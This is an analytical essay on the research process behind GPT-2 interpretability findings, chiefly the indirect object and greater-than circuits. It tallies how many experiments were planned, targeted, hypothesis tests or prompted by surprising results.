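Every sentence in those averages contained a repeated name, so the averages preserved that clue. The team also averaged within each template. Because a template fixes the order of the names, the averages probably also preserved the position signal, which the patching experiments showed is the stronger of the two signals.

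The team fixed this by averaging over the three-name sentences instead. With these averages, removing all three duplicate-token heads cut the circuit's logit difference to 0.60, and removing all four induction heads cut it to 0.97.

If the team had trusted the earlier result, they could have dropped both classes of heads from the circuit. They noticed the problem because the path patching and attention patterns had already given them reason to think these heads mattered. The mistake does not explain the 5% result for the name movers, because the paper used the new averages for all its knockouts.

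### Testing the whole circuit

The backup heads also showed that a circuit can match the model's performance and still leave out parts the model can use. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their circuit against three criteria. F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model, and F(C) is the average logit difference of the circuit C when every head outside C is knocked out.

A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's score of 3.56. Because F is an average over many sentences, a circuit could score too high on half of them and too low on the rest and still appear faithful.

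Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model still agree after the same damage. For any set K of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. Imagine a model with two copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one copy would be perfectly faithful. But if K is that copy, the model keeps working and the circuit fails, which gives a high incompleteness score.

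There are far too many possible sets K to test them all, so the team tried random sets and whole classes of heads, which gave low incompleteness scores. Then they ran a greedy search, which built K one head at a time by adding whichever head from a random handful raised the score most. This found sets with incompleteness of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. The highest-scoring sets mixed heads from different classes, such as one negative name mover, one induction head and both previous-token heads. The team could not identify what was missing from the circuit.

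To test minimality, the team checked whether the circuit needed every head. For each head, they looked for a set K of other heads such that removing the head along with K gave a noticeably different logit difference than removing K alone. The size of the change varied widely. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the logit difference was 0.24, and restoring 8.10 alone raised it to 1.01. For the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the change was only from 0.45 to 0.41. For every head, the change passed the threshold of 1% of the model's logit difference.

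This test is weak because it counts a change in either direction. With heads 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing the third name mover, 9.6, raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Head 9.6 therefore passes the test even though the circuit does better without it in that case.

A simpler circuit shows why the team needed more than one criterion. It left out the backup heads, the negative heads, and the three heads with less focused attention. Its faithfulness score was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, and a lower score means a closer match to the whole model. But random and class-by-class knockouts showed it was incomplete, because the model kept working after knockouts that disabled the simpler circuit. The greedy search, however, found similarly bad cases for both circuits.

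One of the paper's authors later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, the stricter test that Redwood had applied to induction heads. The circuit kept about 50% of the average logit difference with all MLPs running freely, and about 22% with only the direct interactions between its heads. The heads matter, but the proposed connections between them leave out much of how the model does the task.

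The number of heads is not quite settled either. Wang and colleagues counted 28 in a 2022 workshop abstract and in the abstract on the website of ICLR, the conference that published the paper in 2023. In the November 2022 version of the paper, they counted 26 and listed them all in the appendices without explaining the difference. The backup heads are the most likely source of the difference, since a slightly different cut-off would have included more of them, but this is a guess.

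### Prompts that mislead the circuit

If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more errors when the right name is repeated too. The team tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part of the prompt where John gives something away. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences.

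The errors came from repeating the correct name, "Mary", in the extra sentence, not from the longer prompt. When the team repeated "John" there instead as a control, the model preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time.

This supports the general idea of the circuit more than its details. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, and anyone who guessed that the model detects repeated names might have tried them. The model still gets more than three quarters of them right, even though the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Wang and colleagues do not explain how it does this.

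### What the negative and backup heads turned out to do

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained the negative name movers by studying ordinary web text instead of sentences about two people. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it has just occurred. Head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. On the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", which is also in the text, so 10.7 lowers its logit too.

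To measure how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains, they removed everything else the head does. They kept only its attention to tokens the model was already predicting, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' logits. Let D be the average change in the model's predictions after this removal, and D₀ the change after removing the head's direct effect entirely. The share explained is 1 − D/D₀, which came to 76.9%.

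Copy suppression also explains why 10.7 changed so much after the knockout. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly before 10.7 runs, so 10.7 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution before and after the knockout and attributed 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads.

The backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to that name more and copy it. This response depends mostly on some part of the name movers' output other than the direction that raises the name's logit. McDougall and colleagues could not say what that part represents.

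Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several model families on ordinary text. They compared how much a head directly adds to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

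Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup components. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream ends up larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

Wang and colleagues had guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Dropout now looks unnecessary for self-repair, because Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the Pythia models, which McDougall and colleagues note were trained without dropout. McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in these models. Dropout may still have made self-repair stronger in GPT-2.

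The latest dispute is over whether backup heads switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, weakened a component's signal by degrees instead of removing it. They measured its strength as λ, which is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a value halfway between two contrasting prompts, and −1 for the value from the contrasting prompt. If a backup waited for a failure, its contribution should stay flat as λ fell and then jump. Between 1 and −1, they found something close to a straight line:

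contribution = a + γλ

Most of their evidence comes from testing four larger models on true-or-false questions. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all with negative γ. These heads respond to the name movers the same way before and after an ablation.

This can be true even if Gong and colleagues are right to call the backups dormant. Suppose a head has a = 1 and γ = −1. In the intact model its contribution is 1 − 1 = 0, so it looks irrelevant. At λ = 0 its contribution is 1, although the rule is the same. On either account, the researcher has to disturb the name movers to see what the head can do.

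*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium and found that part of it is also used for a different task. But according to Arthur Conmy, one of the circuit's discoverers, GPT-Neo, a model of the same size, does the task by combining MLPs. Nanda relays this remark in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*. Someone who began with GPT-Neo and traced only attention heads could have missed the mechanism.

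### What each experiment waited for

The main chain took at least four rounds of experiments. The team had to find the name movers before tracing their queries, the S-inhibition heads before tracing their inputs, and the induction heads before looking for the previous-token heads. The paper describes the backup heads last, but finding them did not depend on most of this chain, because the team could have knocked out the name movers straight after the first sweep.

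Two classifications are debatable. The team computed the random-token scores to check their hypotheses, but the method was already public and they applied it to every head, so they could have planned this step in advance. The completeness test could count as prompted by a surprise, because the paper introduces it as a response to the backup heads, but a careful team might have run such a test anyway, and there is no record to the contrary.

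| Experiment | Class | Result it waited for |
|---|---|---|
| Knock out each MLP in turn | Planned | None |
| Patch every head's direct route to the output | Planned | None |
| Test whether the name movers copy names | Hypothesis test | Three heads raised the right name's logit and attended to it |
| Apply the copying test to the negative name movers | Targeted | Two heads lowered the right name's logit |
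| Patch routes to the name movers' queries | Targeted | The identity of the name movers |
| Record the name movers' attention with the S-inhibition heads patched | Targeted | Four heads affected the name movers' queries |
| Separate the token and position signals | Hypothesis test | The S-inhibition heads attended to the second use of the name but steered attention away from the first |
| Patch routes to the S-inhibition heads' queries, keys and values | Targeted | The identity of the S-inhibition heads |
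| Patch routes to the induction heads' keys and queries | Hypothesis test | Two heads attended to the token after the name's first use |
| Score every head on repeated random tokens | Planned | None, though the team used it to check earlier results |
| Patch the position signal in the duplicate-token and induction heads | Hypothesis test | Both kinds of head attended according to the name's first position |
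| Knock out all the name movers together | Targeted | The identity of the name movers |
| Repeat the output sweep without the name movers | Surprise-prompted | The knockout cost only 5% |
| Examine how the backup heads attend and copy | Surprise-prompted | The knockout cost only 5%, and the repeated sweep then found the heads |
| Repeat knockouts with averages over three-name sentences | Surprise-prompted | Knocking out the duplicate-token and induction heads had little effect |
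| Test the circuit's faithfulness | Targeted | The proposed circuit |
| Test the circuit's completeness | Targeted, perhaps surprise-prompted | The proposed circuit and the discovery of the backup heads |
| Test the circuit's minimality | Targeted | The proposed circuit |
| Repeat the right name in an extra sentence | Hypothesis test | The circuit appeared to rule out repeated names |

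## How was the greater-than circuit found, and what did it inherit from earlier work?

Michael Hanna and Ollie Liu began the greater-than study in REMIX, a month-long Redwood Research programme in the winter of 2022–23. Participants tried to explain model behaviours in the style of Redwood's recent work on induction heads and indirect object identification. Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the indirect object study, supervised the experiments and the writing. The team therefore started with a model that others had already analysed and a procedure that had worked on it.

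### The year-span task

A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is any two-digit number from 33 to 99. Hanna and colleagues generated such prompts from 120 nouns, with centuries from 11 to 17 and final two digits (YY) from 02 to 98. They left out years like 1700 because GPT-2's tokenizer encodes them as a single token, so "17" followed by "00" would never have appeared in training.

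The name task had one right answer and one obvious wrong one, but here there are many of each. The team therefore added up probabilities instead of comparing two logits:

probability difference = Σ p(y) over years y > YY − Σ p(y) over years y ≤ YY

The team scored GPT-2 small on the probability it gave to years after the start year minus the probability it gave to the other years. The model averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts. A model could get a perfect score by always answering 99, so the team also measured the cutoff sharpness, p(YY+1) − p(YY−1), which is positive only if the probability rises around the start year. GPT-2 scored 6.0%, which is low because it spreads its probability over many years.

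For the comparison input, the team replaced the last two digits of the start year with "01". If the war began in 1732, a component that normally boosts years after 32 will then boost years after 01, including many wrong ones. A mid-century year such as 50 would have worked less well, because the component would have boosted only years after 50, which are all correct for this war.

### Working back from the output

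The first sweep patched the direct route to the output from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs. MLPs 8 to 11 had the largest effects, along with head 9.1 (head 1 of layer 9). An MLP can't read the start year from an earlier position, so some heads had to bring it. To find them, the team patched every component's routes through each of the four MLPs, starting with the last:

| Sweep through | Routes from there to the output | Components that mattered most |
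|---|---|---|
| MLP 11 | Direct | MLPs 8, 9 and 10 |
| MLP 10 | Direct, and through MLP 11 | MLPs 8 and 9 |
| MLP 9 | Direct, and through the later MLPs | MLP 8 and head 9.1 |
| MLP 8 | Direct, and through the later MLPs | Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11 |

To test the resulting circuit, the team gave the model the real start year only along the circuit's routes and "01" everywhere else. The probability difference was 72.7%. The paper reports this as 89.5% of the original score, although dividing the two published scores gives 89.0%. When the team swapped the inputs, using "01" only along the circuit's routes, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave more probability to wrong years than to right ones.

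Other circuits of similar size and location did very badly if they broke every path from the start year through a head and an MLP to the output, so an arbitrary handful of late components would probably not have passed the test.

### A procedure taken from the name task

Hanna and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output, as Wang and colleagues had done. They therefore knew what kind of experiment to run at each step, and needed the previous results only to decide where to run it.

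Wang and colleagues had traced only attention heads. Hanna and colleagues adapted the procedure to include the MLPs from the first sweep, because comparing two years requires some computation on the start year. If they had traced only heads, they would have found the ones that carry the start year but not the components that do the comparison.

Finding the circuit needed only two rounds of experiments, and testing it needed a third. Once the first sweep had picked out the four MLPs, the team could have run the next four sweeps at the same time, because the possible routes between MLPs 8 and 11 follow from the model's architecture. The waits between rounds were short, since the path-patching experiments took no more than an hour on one GPU and the whole final set took less than a day.

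Hanna and colleagues don't report a completeness test like the earlier study's. Their −36.6% result doesn't rule out backup components, because the corrupted circuit pushes the model towards wrong years and could outweigh a working backup.

The paper ends with instructions for applying the procedure to other behaviours. To study factual recall, it suggests pairing "Paris is the capital of" with "Rome is the capital of" and measuring the probability of France minus that of Italy. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of language models in different languages, cites both GPT-2 papers and calls path patching the most standard technique in the field. It says the method's main advantage is its wide adoption, which lets researchers check their results against earlier ones.

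### The odd behaviour of MLP 8

Next, the team looked at what each component in the circuit does. The heads attend to the start year, and the logit lens showed that they raise the logit of that year. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after it, and MLP 11 raises the logits of roughly the first 50 years after it. It therefore seems that the heads pass the start year to the MLPs, which turn it into a range of valid answers.

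MLP 8 did not fit. The first sweep had picked it out for its direct effect on the output, but the logit lens showed the same diagonal pattern as the heads, with no sign of a comparison. The team suggested that MLP 8 works mainly through the later MLPs, and tested this by corrupting the direct and indirect routes separately:

| Component | Drop when its direct route is corrupted | Drop when its indirect routes are corrupted |
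|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 is the last component, so all of its effect is direct. Separating direct from indirect effects explains why MLP 8 matters even though it doesn't appear to compare years, but not what it contributes to the later MLPs.

Another of the team's expectations proved wrong when they traced the heads' own inputs. In the first version of the paper, from April 2023, they ignored the heads' queries and keys because the heads attend to the start year in both the normal and the "01" prompts. The final version reports that how strongly the heads attend to the start year varies with the year, and that they attend to it rather weakly when it is 01. Corrupting the queries and keys reduced the circuit's performance by 15%, while corrupting the values disrupted it completely.

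The values depend mostly on MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. In the first version of the paper, the team wrote that testing this extended circuit would take too much compute. In the final version, the extended circuit scored 71.5%, nearly as high as the smaller circuit. However, the team left the heads' queries uncorrupted and did not trace what feeds them.

### Years in order

The team then asked whether the MLPs use an orderly representation of numbers. They had reason to check because earlier work on modular addition had found that a small network's number representations became structured when it began to generalise. PCA showed a similar order in the vectors entering GPT-2's MLPs and in the outputs of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, but not in the outputs of head 7.8, which is outside it.

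Removing the directions that PCA found made little difference. The final version adds a stronger test with LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear classifier could use to recover a chosen piece of information. The probability difference was still 64.7% after the team applied LEACE to the heads' outputs.

This is about a fifth lower than the normal 81.7%, though Hanna and colleagues call it only slightly lower. The drop is larger than the one from corrupting MLP 8's direct route. So linear information about the year probably matters, though the model can do much of the task without it.

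### How neurons share the comparison

To see how an MLP could compare years, the team chose MLP 10, which has a large direct effect on the output. They patched the direct path from each of its 3,072 neurons to the output, and for most neurons this had almost no effect.

None of the important neurons does the comparison alone, and in fact no single neuron could. A neuron's direct contribution to the logit of year y is

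a(YY) · w(y)

where a is the neuron's activation, which depends on the start year, and w is a fixed set of output weights. The activation can make the pattern in w stronger or weaker but can't change its shape. Suppose an invented neuron raises every year after 50. It is useful for a war that began in 1750, but for one that began in 1720 it leaves out the years from 21 to 50, however active it is. The correct cutoff has to move with the start year.

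Several neurons together can move the cutoff. If a second neuron raises the scores of years 21 to 50 and is active only for early start years, the pair can produce two different cutoffs. Adding up the ten most important neurons in MLP 10 gave a rough version of greater-than, and using 100 or 200 gave a sharper one. The real neurons are less regular than the invented pair. For example, one always raises the scores of later years, while another lowers the scores of all years when the start year is close to the end of the century.

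The logit lens leaves out the rescaling step before the logits, so the team repeated the analysis by patching the neurons' direct routes and found essentially the same patterns.

### Memorising or computing

These neurons could be doing arithmetic, or they could hold a memorised table of which years come after which. The team looked for evidence by trying the circuit on other prompts:

| Prompt | What GPT-2 does | Share of performance the year-span circuit recovers |
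|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Predicts later years | 98.8% |
| "The price of that watch ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | Predicts larger numbers | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Predicts larger numbers | 67.8% |
| "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Predicts later years, wrongly | Over 90% |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | Repeats YY | Uses other components |

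The first sweep had given almost the same picture for the number sequence as for the original task, so the team tried the original circuit on it, but the circuit was unexpectedly insufficient. A closer look at the patching results showed that MLP 8 also relied on MLP 7, which relied on heads 6.1 and 7.11. Adding these three components raised the recovery to 90.3%. In the first version, the recovery was 52.7% before the addition and 82.8% after it. The boundary between the two circuits is somewhat uncertain, because the team's conference poster lists head 6.1 as part of the original one.

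When prompts called for an earlier year, GPT-2 used the same circuit and gave a later one. The team says this led them to test the model on random sequences of numbers from one century, which call for neither larger nor smaller numbers. After short sequences, GPT-2 mostly predicted a number larger than the last one, but this preference faded as the sequences grew and was gone by about 20 numbers. The greater-than circuit was responsible for this preference too, so it seems to be something of a default when GPT-2 continues a series of years.

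Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies somewhere between a lookup table tied to one sentence and a general understanding of order, because it also works for prices but not for "smaller than". They point out that the whole circuit could still be a lookup table, with heads that deliver the start year and MLPs that have memorised the valid answers. The abstract of the first version called the mechanism "general", but the final abstract leaves that word out.

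### Number comparison in newer models

Later work on a larger model found the causal role for ordered numbers that the GPT-2 team could not establish. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The numbers lie on a curve inside the model, but replacing each number's position along a single straight direction is enough to change the answer. One attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the model holds the sum

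x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ convert each number into a distance along its direction. Some MLP neurons then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in the next layer combine these results into one answer. Hindupur and colleagues also credit a 2025 paper by El-Shangiti and colleagues with finding linear directions that encode numbers and affect a model's output.

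The choice of method may explain part of the difference from GPT-2. PCA can find directions that the model doesn't use. When the PCA directions had no causal effect, Hindupur and colleagues used a search trained to find directions that change the answer. But they also used a much more capable model and a different task, so their result doesn't show that GPT-2 works the same way.

Other models may compare numbers differently. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". In the four Qwen models, the answer first became visible in the layer where one or two heads had the largest effect. In Llama 3 and Gemma 2, it was visible before the most important head's layer, so that head could not have created it.

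Bhardia and colleagues went on to path patching only in the Qwen models, because they saw no clear set of heads to trace back from in the other two. A chain of experiments like this can therefore stop after the first sweep. Their reason is less convincing for Llama 3, where the top head's score was 2.6 times the next one's, a wider gap than in the largest Qwen model.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ran the year-span task on three models with about a billion active parameters. Xu used the same procedure in each model to pick five heads by their attention patterns, then ablated them. Accuracy fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia, 1 in OLMo and 5 in OLMoE, while ablating random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The procedure was easy to reuse, but it identified an important set of heads in only one of the three models. It also did not cover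 MLPs, which do the comparison in GPT-2.

The GPT-2 circuit has become a test case for automatic methods, including the cross-layer transcoders in Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*.

### Where the surprises came

The recorded surprises came when the team interpreted the main circuit's parts, traced the circuit back to the input and tried it on other prompts, not during the experiments that found it. According to the contribution statement, Hanna and Liu ran initial experiments before Hanna developed the published set. The paper doesn't describe the initial experiments, so earlier surprises may be missing.

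Two experiments are hard to classify. The split counts as surprise-prompted because the team ran it to explain the conflict with the first sweep, though the paper calls MLP 8's pattern "unusual" without saying what the team had expected. The LEACE test followed a failed attempt to show that the ordered years matter, and the team may have added it because of that failure or because a reviewer asked for a stronger test.

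| Experiment | Class | Result it waited for |
|---|---|---|
| Measure GPT-2's performance on year-span prompts | Planned | None |
| Patch every head's and MLP's direct route to the output | Planned | None |
| Patch routes through MLPs 8 to 11 | Targeted | These MLPs had the largest direct effects |
| Test the circuit alone, and the model with the circuit corrupted | Targeted | The proposed circuit |
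| Examine the heads' attention and apply the logit lens to the circuit | Targeted | The proposed circuit |
| Separate the MLPs' direct and indirect effects | Surprise-prompted | MLP 8 raised the start year instead of later years |
| Patch routes to the heads' values | Targeted | The identity of the heads |
| Patch the heads' queries and keys | Surprise-prompted | The heads' attention varied with the start year |
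| Test the circuit extended back to the input | Targeted | The components that feed the heads |
| Apply PCA to the MLPs' inputs and the heads' outputs | Targeted | The proposed circuit |
| Remove the directions found by PCA | Hypothesis test | The start years lay in order |
| Remove linear information about the year with LEACE | Hypothesis test, perhaps surprise-prompted | Removing the PCA directions had little effect |
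| Patch each neuron in MLP 10 and examine the most important ones | Targeted | MLP 10 had a large direct effect |
| Test the circuit on related prompts | Targeted | The proposed circuit |
| Look for missing components on number sequences | Surprise-prompted | The circuit recovered only 67.8% of performance |
| Run the model on random number sequences | Surprise-prompted | GPT-2 predicted later years where earlier ones were needed |

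## How many experiments were run only because an earlier result was a surprise?

Researchers ran 8 of the 63 experiments in the four tables only because an earlier result had contradicted their expectations. Another 38 depended on an earlier result that was not a surprise, and the remaining 17 did not depend on any earlier result. These counts are based on one reading of the published record, and another reader would probably classify some experiments differently.

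| Investigation | Planned | Targeted | Hypothesis test | Surprise-prompted | Total | Smallest number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| Modular addition | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 5 |
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 19 | 5 |
| Greater-than | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| All four | 17 | 21 | 17 | 8 | 63 | – |

Of all the experiments, 73% depended on an earlier result, and 13% were prompted by a surprising one. Seven surprises prompted the eight experiments in the latter group, because the knockout of the name movers led to two experiments.

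### The number of rounds

The last column gives the length of the longest chain in which each experiment needed the previous one's result. In the indirect object study, the team found the name movers, then the S-inhibition heads, then the induction heads, then the previous-token heads, and could test the whole circuit only in the fifth round. In the modular addition study, the chain starts with the heat maps, followed by the Fourier transform of the embedding, the transform of the output weights, the neurons' activations along the ten directions, and finally the replacement of parts of the network with formulas.

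Hanna and colleagues had their main greater-than circuit after two rounds of experiments. Tracing it back to the input made the chain longer, because they had to find which early MLPs feed the heads' values, and then what feeds those MLPs, before they could test the extended circuit.

The figure for induction heads is based on counting the two papers as separate projects, each needing two rounds. Counted as one project, they needed four rounds, because the second paper scored heads with a test derived from the first.

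Surprises explain little of why experiments had to wait for earlier results. The modular addition analysis took as many rounds as the indirect object identification analysis, though none of its experiments was confirmed to have been prompted by a surprise. Leaving out all eight confirmed surprise-prompted experiments would not shorten any of the chains.

The real projects probably took many more rounds. Nanda and Lieberum's 2022 post *A mechanistic interpretability analysis of grokking* describes a line of work that the modular addition table leaves out. With plenty of data, the addition network improved suddenly on both training and test examples. This suggested that other tasks with a sudden improvement would show grokking if the training data were scarce enough. Nanda confirmed this on several tasks, but had to find the right amount of data for each by manual binary search, using each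 result to choose the next amount to try. For five-digit addition, the right amount was about 700 examples. Narrowing a range of 12,800 examples to 100 by binary search takes seven rounds. Including this work would add only one hypothesis test to the table, but could more than double the number of rounds.

### A low count and a high count

The figure of eight depends on how much evidence of surprise one requires. The low count includes an experiment only if the paper says an earlier result surprised the team or contradicted a stated expectation. The high count adds the four experiments marked "perhaps surprise-prompted" in the earlier tables.

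| Experiment | Evidence of surprise | Counts that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the output sweep without the name movers | The paper says "To our surprise" | Low, main and high |
| Examine the backup heads | The same surprise | Low, main and high |
| Patch the greater-than heads' queries and keys | The paper says that attention should in theory be nearly constant, but it varied | Low, main and high |
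| Compare large and small models' losses position by position | The paper says that one might expect larger models to score better, but they did not | Low, main and high |
| Repeat knockouts with averages over three-name sentences | The companion post reports that the first knockouts did little | Main and high |
| Separate the MLPs' direct and indirect effects | The paper calls MLP 8 "unusual" | Main and high |
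| Look for missing components on number sequences | The first sweep looked almost the same as before, but the circuit recovered only 67.8% | Main and high |
| Run GPT-2 on random number sequences | GPT-2 gave later years where the prompt needed earlier ones | Main and high |
| Compare token losses before and after the bump | The bump was probably unexpected, but neither paper says so | High |
| Apply a Fourier transform to the embedding | The paper calls the periodicity surprising, but not what the team had expected instead | High |
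| Test the indirect object circuit's completeness | The backup heads motivated the test, but the team might have run it anyway | High |
| Remove linear information about the year with LEACE | An earlier removal had little effect, but a reviewer may have asked for the test | High |

The low count is 4 of 63 experiments (6%), and the high count is 12 (19%). Counting only experiments prompted by a result explicitly described with the word "surprise" leaves two, both from the same knockout. The number of result-dependent experiments stays at 46 under all of these counts, because any experiment removed from the surprise-prompted class is reclassified as a targeted experiment or a hypothesis test, which also depend on earlier results.

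The induction-head count may be too low for another reason. Olsson and colleagues admit that the first definition of an induction head was vague, more like a group of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Few definite predictions follow from a vague definition, so it is hard to say afterwards which results contradicted it.

### Counting a sweep as many experiments

The tables count a sweep over all heads as one experiment. For the indirect object study, one can instead count each component in a sweep as a separate test, leaving out heads too late in the model to affect the receiver. Each experiment that was not a sweep still counts once.

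| Class | Experiments | Share | Single tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 3 | 16% | 300 | 30% |
| Targeted | 8 | 42% | 414 | 41% |
| Hypothesis test | 5 | 26% | 148 | 15% |
| Surprise-prompted | 3 | 16% | 143 | 14% |
| Total | 19 | 100% | 1,005 | 100% |

The planned share nearly doubles, mainly because two of the three planned experiments covered all 144 heads. The surprise-prompted share hardly changes, because one of the surprise-prompted experiments also covered every head.

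In the other studies, counting each test separately lets one experiment dominate the total. The planned ablations in the induction-head study took more than 50,000 runs. In the greater-than study, the targeted sweep of MLP 10 covered 3,072 neurons, about three times as many tests as the whole indirect object study. The count therefore mostly measures how many parts a model has. Counting this way also leaves the number of rounds unchanged, since all the tests in one sweep can run together.

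### Choosing a target or designing a new experiment

Of the 46 result-dependent experiments, 21 needed an earlier result only to choose the target. Someone could have written most of these in advance as instructions with the target left blank, such as "patch the routes into whichever heads matter most", and a program could have filled it in.

Of the 35 experiments on GPT-2 small, 16 were targeted, compared with only 5 of the 28 in the other two investigations. Path patching probably explains much of the difference. It gave Wang and colleagues a procedure for working backwards from the output, so they mostly used each result to decide where to apply it next, and Hanna and colleagues could reuse it. The researchers who studied modular addition had no such procedure and had to invent most of their tests as they went along. The numbers are small, though, and the investigations also differ in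 the size and kind of model.

In all eight surprise-prompted experiments, the researchers used the surprise to decide where to look, then investigated with methods they already had. They repeated a sweep with some heads switched off, changed the averages in a knockout, patched a different route, ran the model on new prompts or compared losses in a new way.

The new designs came mostly from hypothesis tests. Wang and colleagues built sentences in which the token signal and the position signal conflicted, so that they could separate the two. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture of their models to test whether smeared keys would make in-context learning appear earlier. Nanda and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with trigonometric formulas. Each of these experiments depended on a specific explanation, and it is harder to leave a blank in a plan for an explanation than for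 the name of a head. Hypothesis tests are therefore a bigger obstacle to planning everything in advance than surprises are, at least in these four cases.

### Central mechanisms, corrections and extensions

All eight surprise-prompted experiments corrected or extended an account whose main parts the researchers already had.

In the work on induction heads, only one experiment was run just because an earlier result was a surprise. It explained why a measure of in-context learning came out nearly the same for small and large models. Researchers found the mechanism through planned measurements and hypothesis tests. The bump in the loss curve led Chris Olah to the connection with in-context learning, so if the bump was a surprise, then a surprise also helped to start the second paper.

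The doubt matters most for modular addition. No experiment there is confirmed to have been prompted by a surprise, but the Fourier transform of the embedding may have been, and it led to the algorithm and to most of the later experiments. In a later review of his post, Nanda called the algorithm "non-trivial and unexpected". He was describing the answer he reached, so the remark doesn't show whether a failed expectation made him try the transform.

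In the indirect object study, the team found the three main classes of head through the backward chain, with no recorded surprise. The surprising knockout result then led the team to add eight backup heads, almost a third of the final circuit's 26, and to change how it tested the circuit. However, the model normally relies on other heads to copy the name. A surprise also led the team to change the averages it used, which corrected a mistake that could have made it discard the duplicate-token and induction heads, both part of the central mechanism.

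For greater-than, all four surprise-prompted experiments came after the team had found the main circuit.

### Biases in the count

The count of experiments prompted by surprises is probably too low because it misses unpublished dead ends, and even published material gets trimmed. In a review of the grokking post, Nanda says that peer review improved the experiments and the writing but moved some of the more interesting speculation to an appendix.

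Dramatic retelling biases the count in the opposite direction. Surprises are more memorable than routine sweeps, so researchers may describe them more fully and present an ordinary check as a response to one. Wang and colleagues call their section on the backup heads a "story", and on AXRP Nanda told a simpler version in which deleting a head makes another head in the next layer take over. In the paper, the team removed three heads together, and the eight backups were in three layers, including both layers the removed heads came from. The published record doesn't show which of these two biases is larger.

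The four investigations are also famous successes, and the researchers chose problems that looked manageable. Nanda writes that he picked, partly by accident, a problem that was unusually easy to analyse in this way. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because a simple algorithm could solve it. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, they found that some of the heads acting directly on the output did not attend to the two names, which suggested more complicated behaviour. Researchers working on harder problems may meet more surprises, or give up before they have anything to publish.

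These cases also look more typical than they are because they are famous. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect object circuit and names its main classes of head, though it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. But even modular addition has no single standard circuit. McCracken and colleagues point out that a network can learn a different one if the training settings change.

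The four investigations also share authors, so they are not independent of one another. Nanda is an author of both induction-head papers and the modular addition paper, Jacob Steinhardt of the modular addition and indirect object papers, and Alexandre Variengien of both GPT-2 papers. The similarities between the investigations may partly reflect the habits of one small research community.

### Counts from other sciences

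Kevin Dunbar followed four molecular biology laboratories for a year, reading drafts and sitting in on meetings (xcorr, *how real science labs work*, 2014). He found that more than half of the data in the laboratories he studied was unexpected, perhaps the best-known measure of surprise in working science. In some laboratories the figure was above 75%, according to an account reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *learning from science*.

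Dunbar's percentages are much higher than 13%, but they give the share of data that was unexpected, whereas the 13% is the share of experiments that researchers ran because of an unexpected result. Many surprises lead to no new experiment. Nanda said in the comments on the grokking post that it was "very surprising" that the network seemed to weaken its memorised answers while still building the algorithm, but that he had not looked into it closely enough to be confident. Olsson and colleagues reported no experiment to explain why removing most heads seemed to improve in-context learning.

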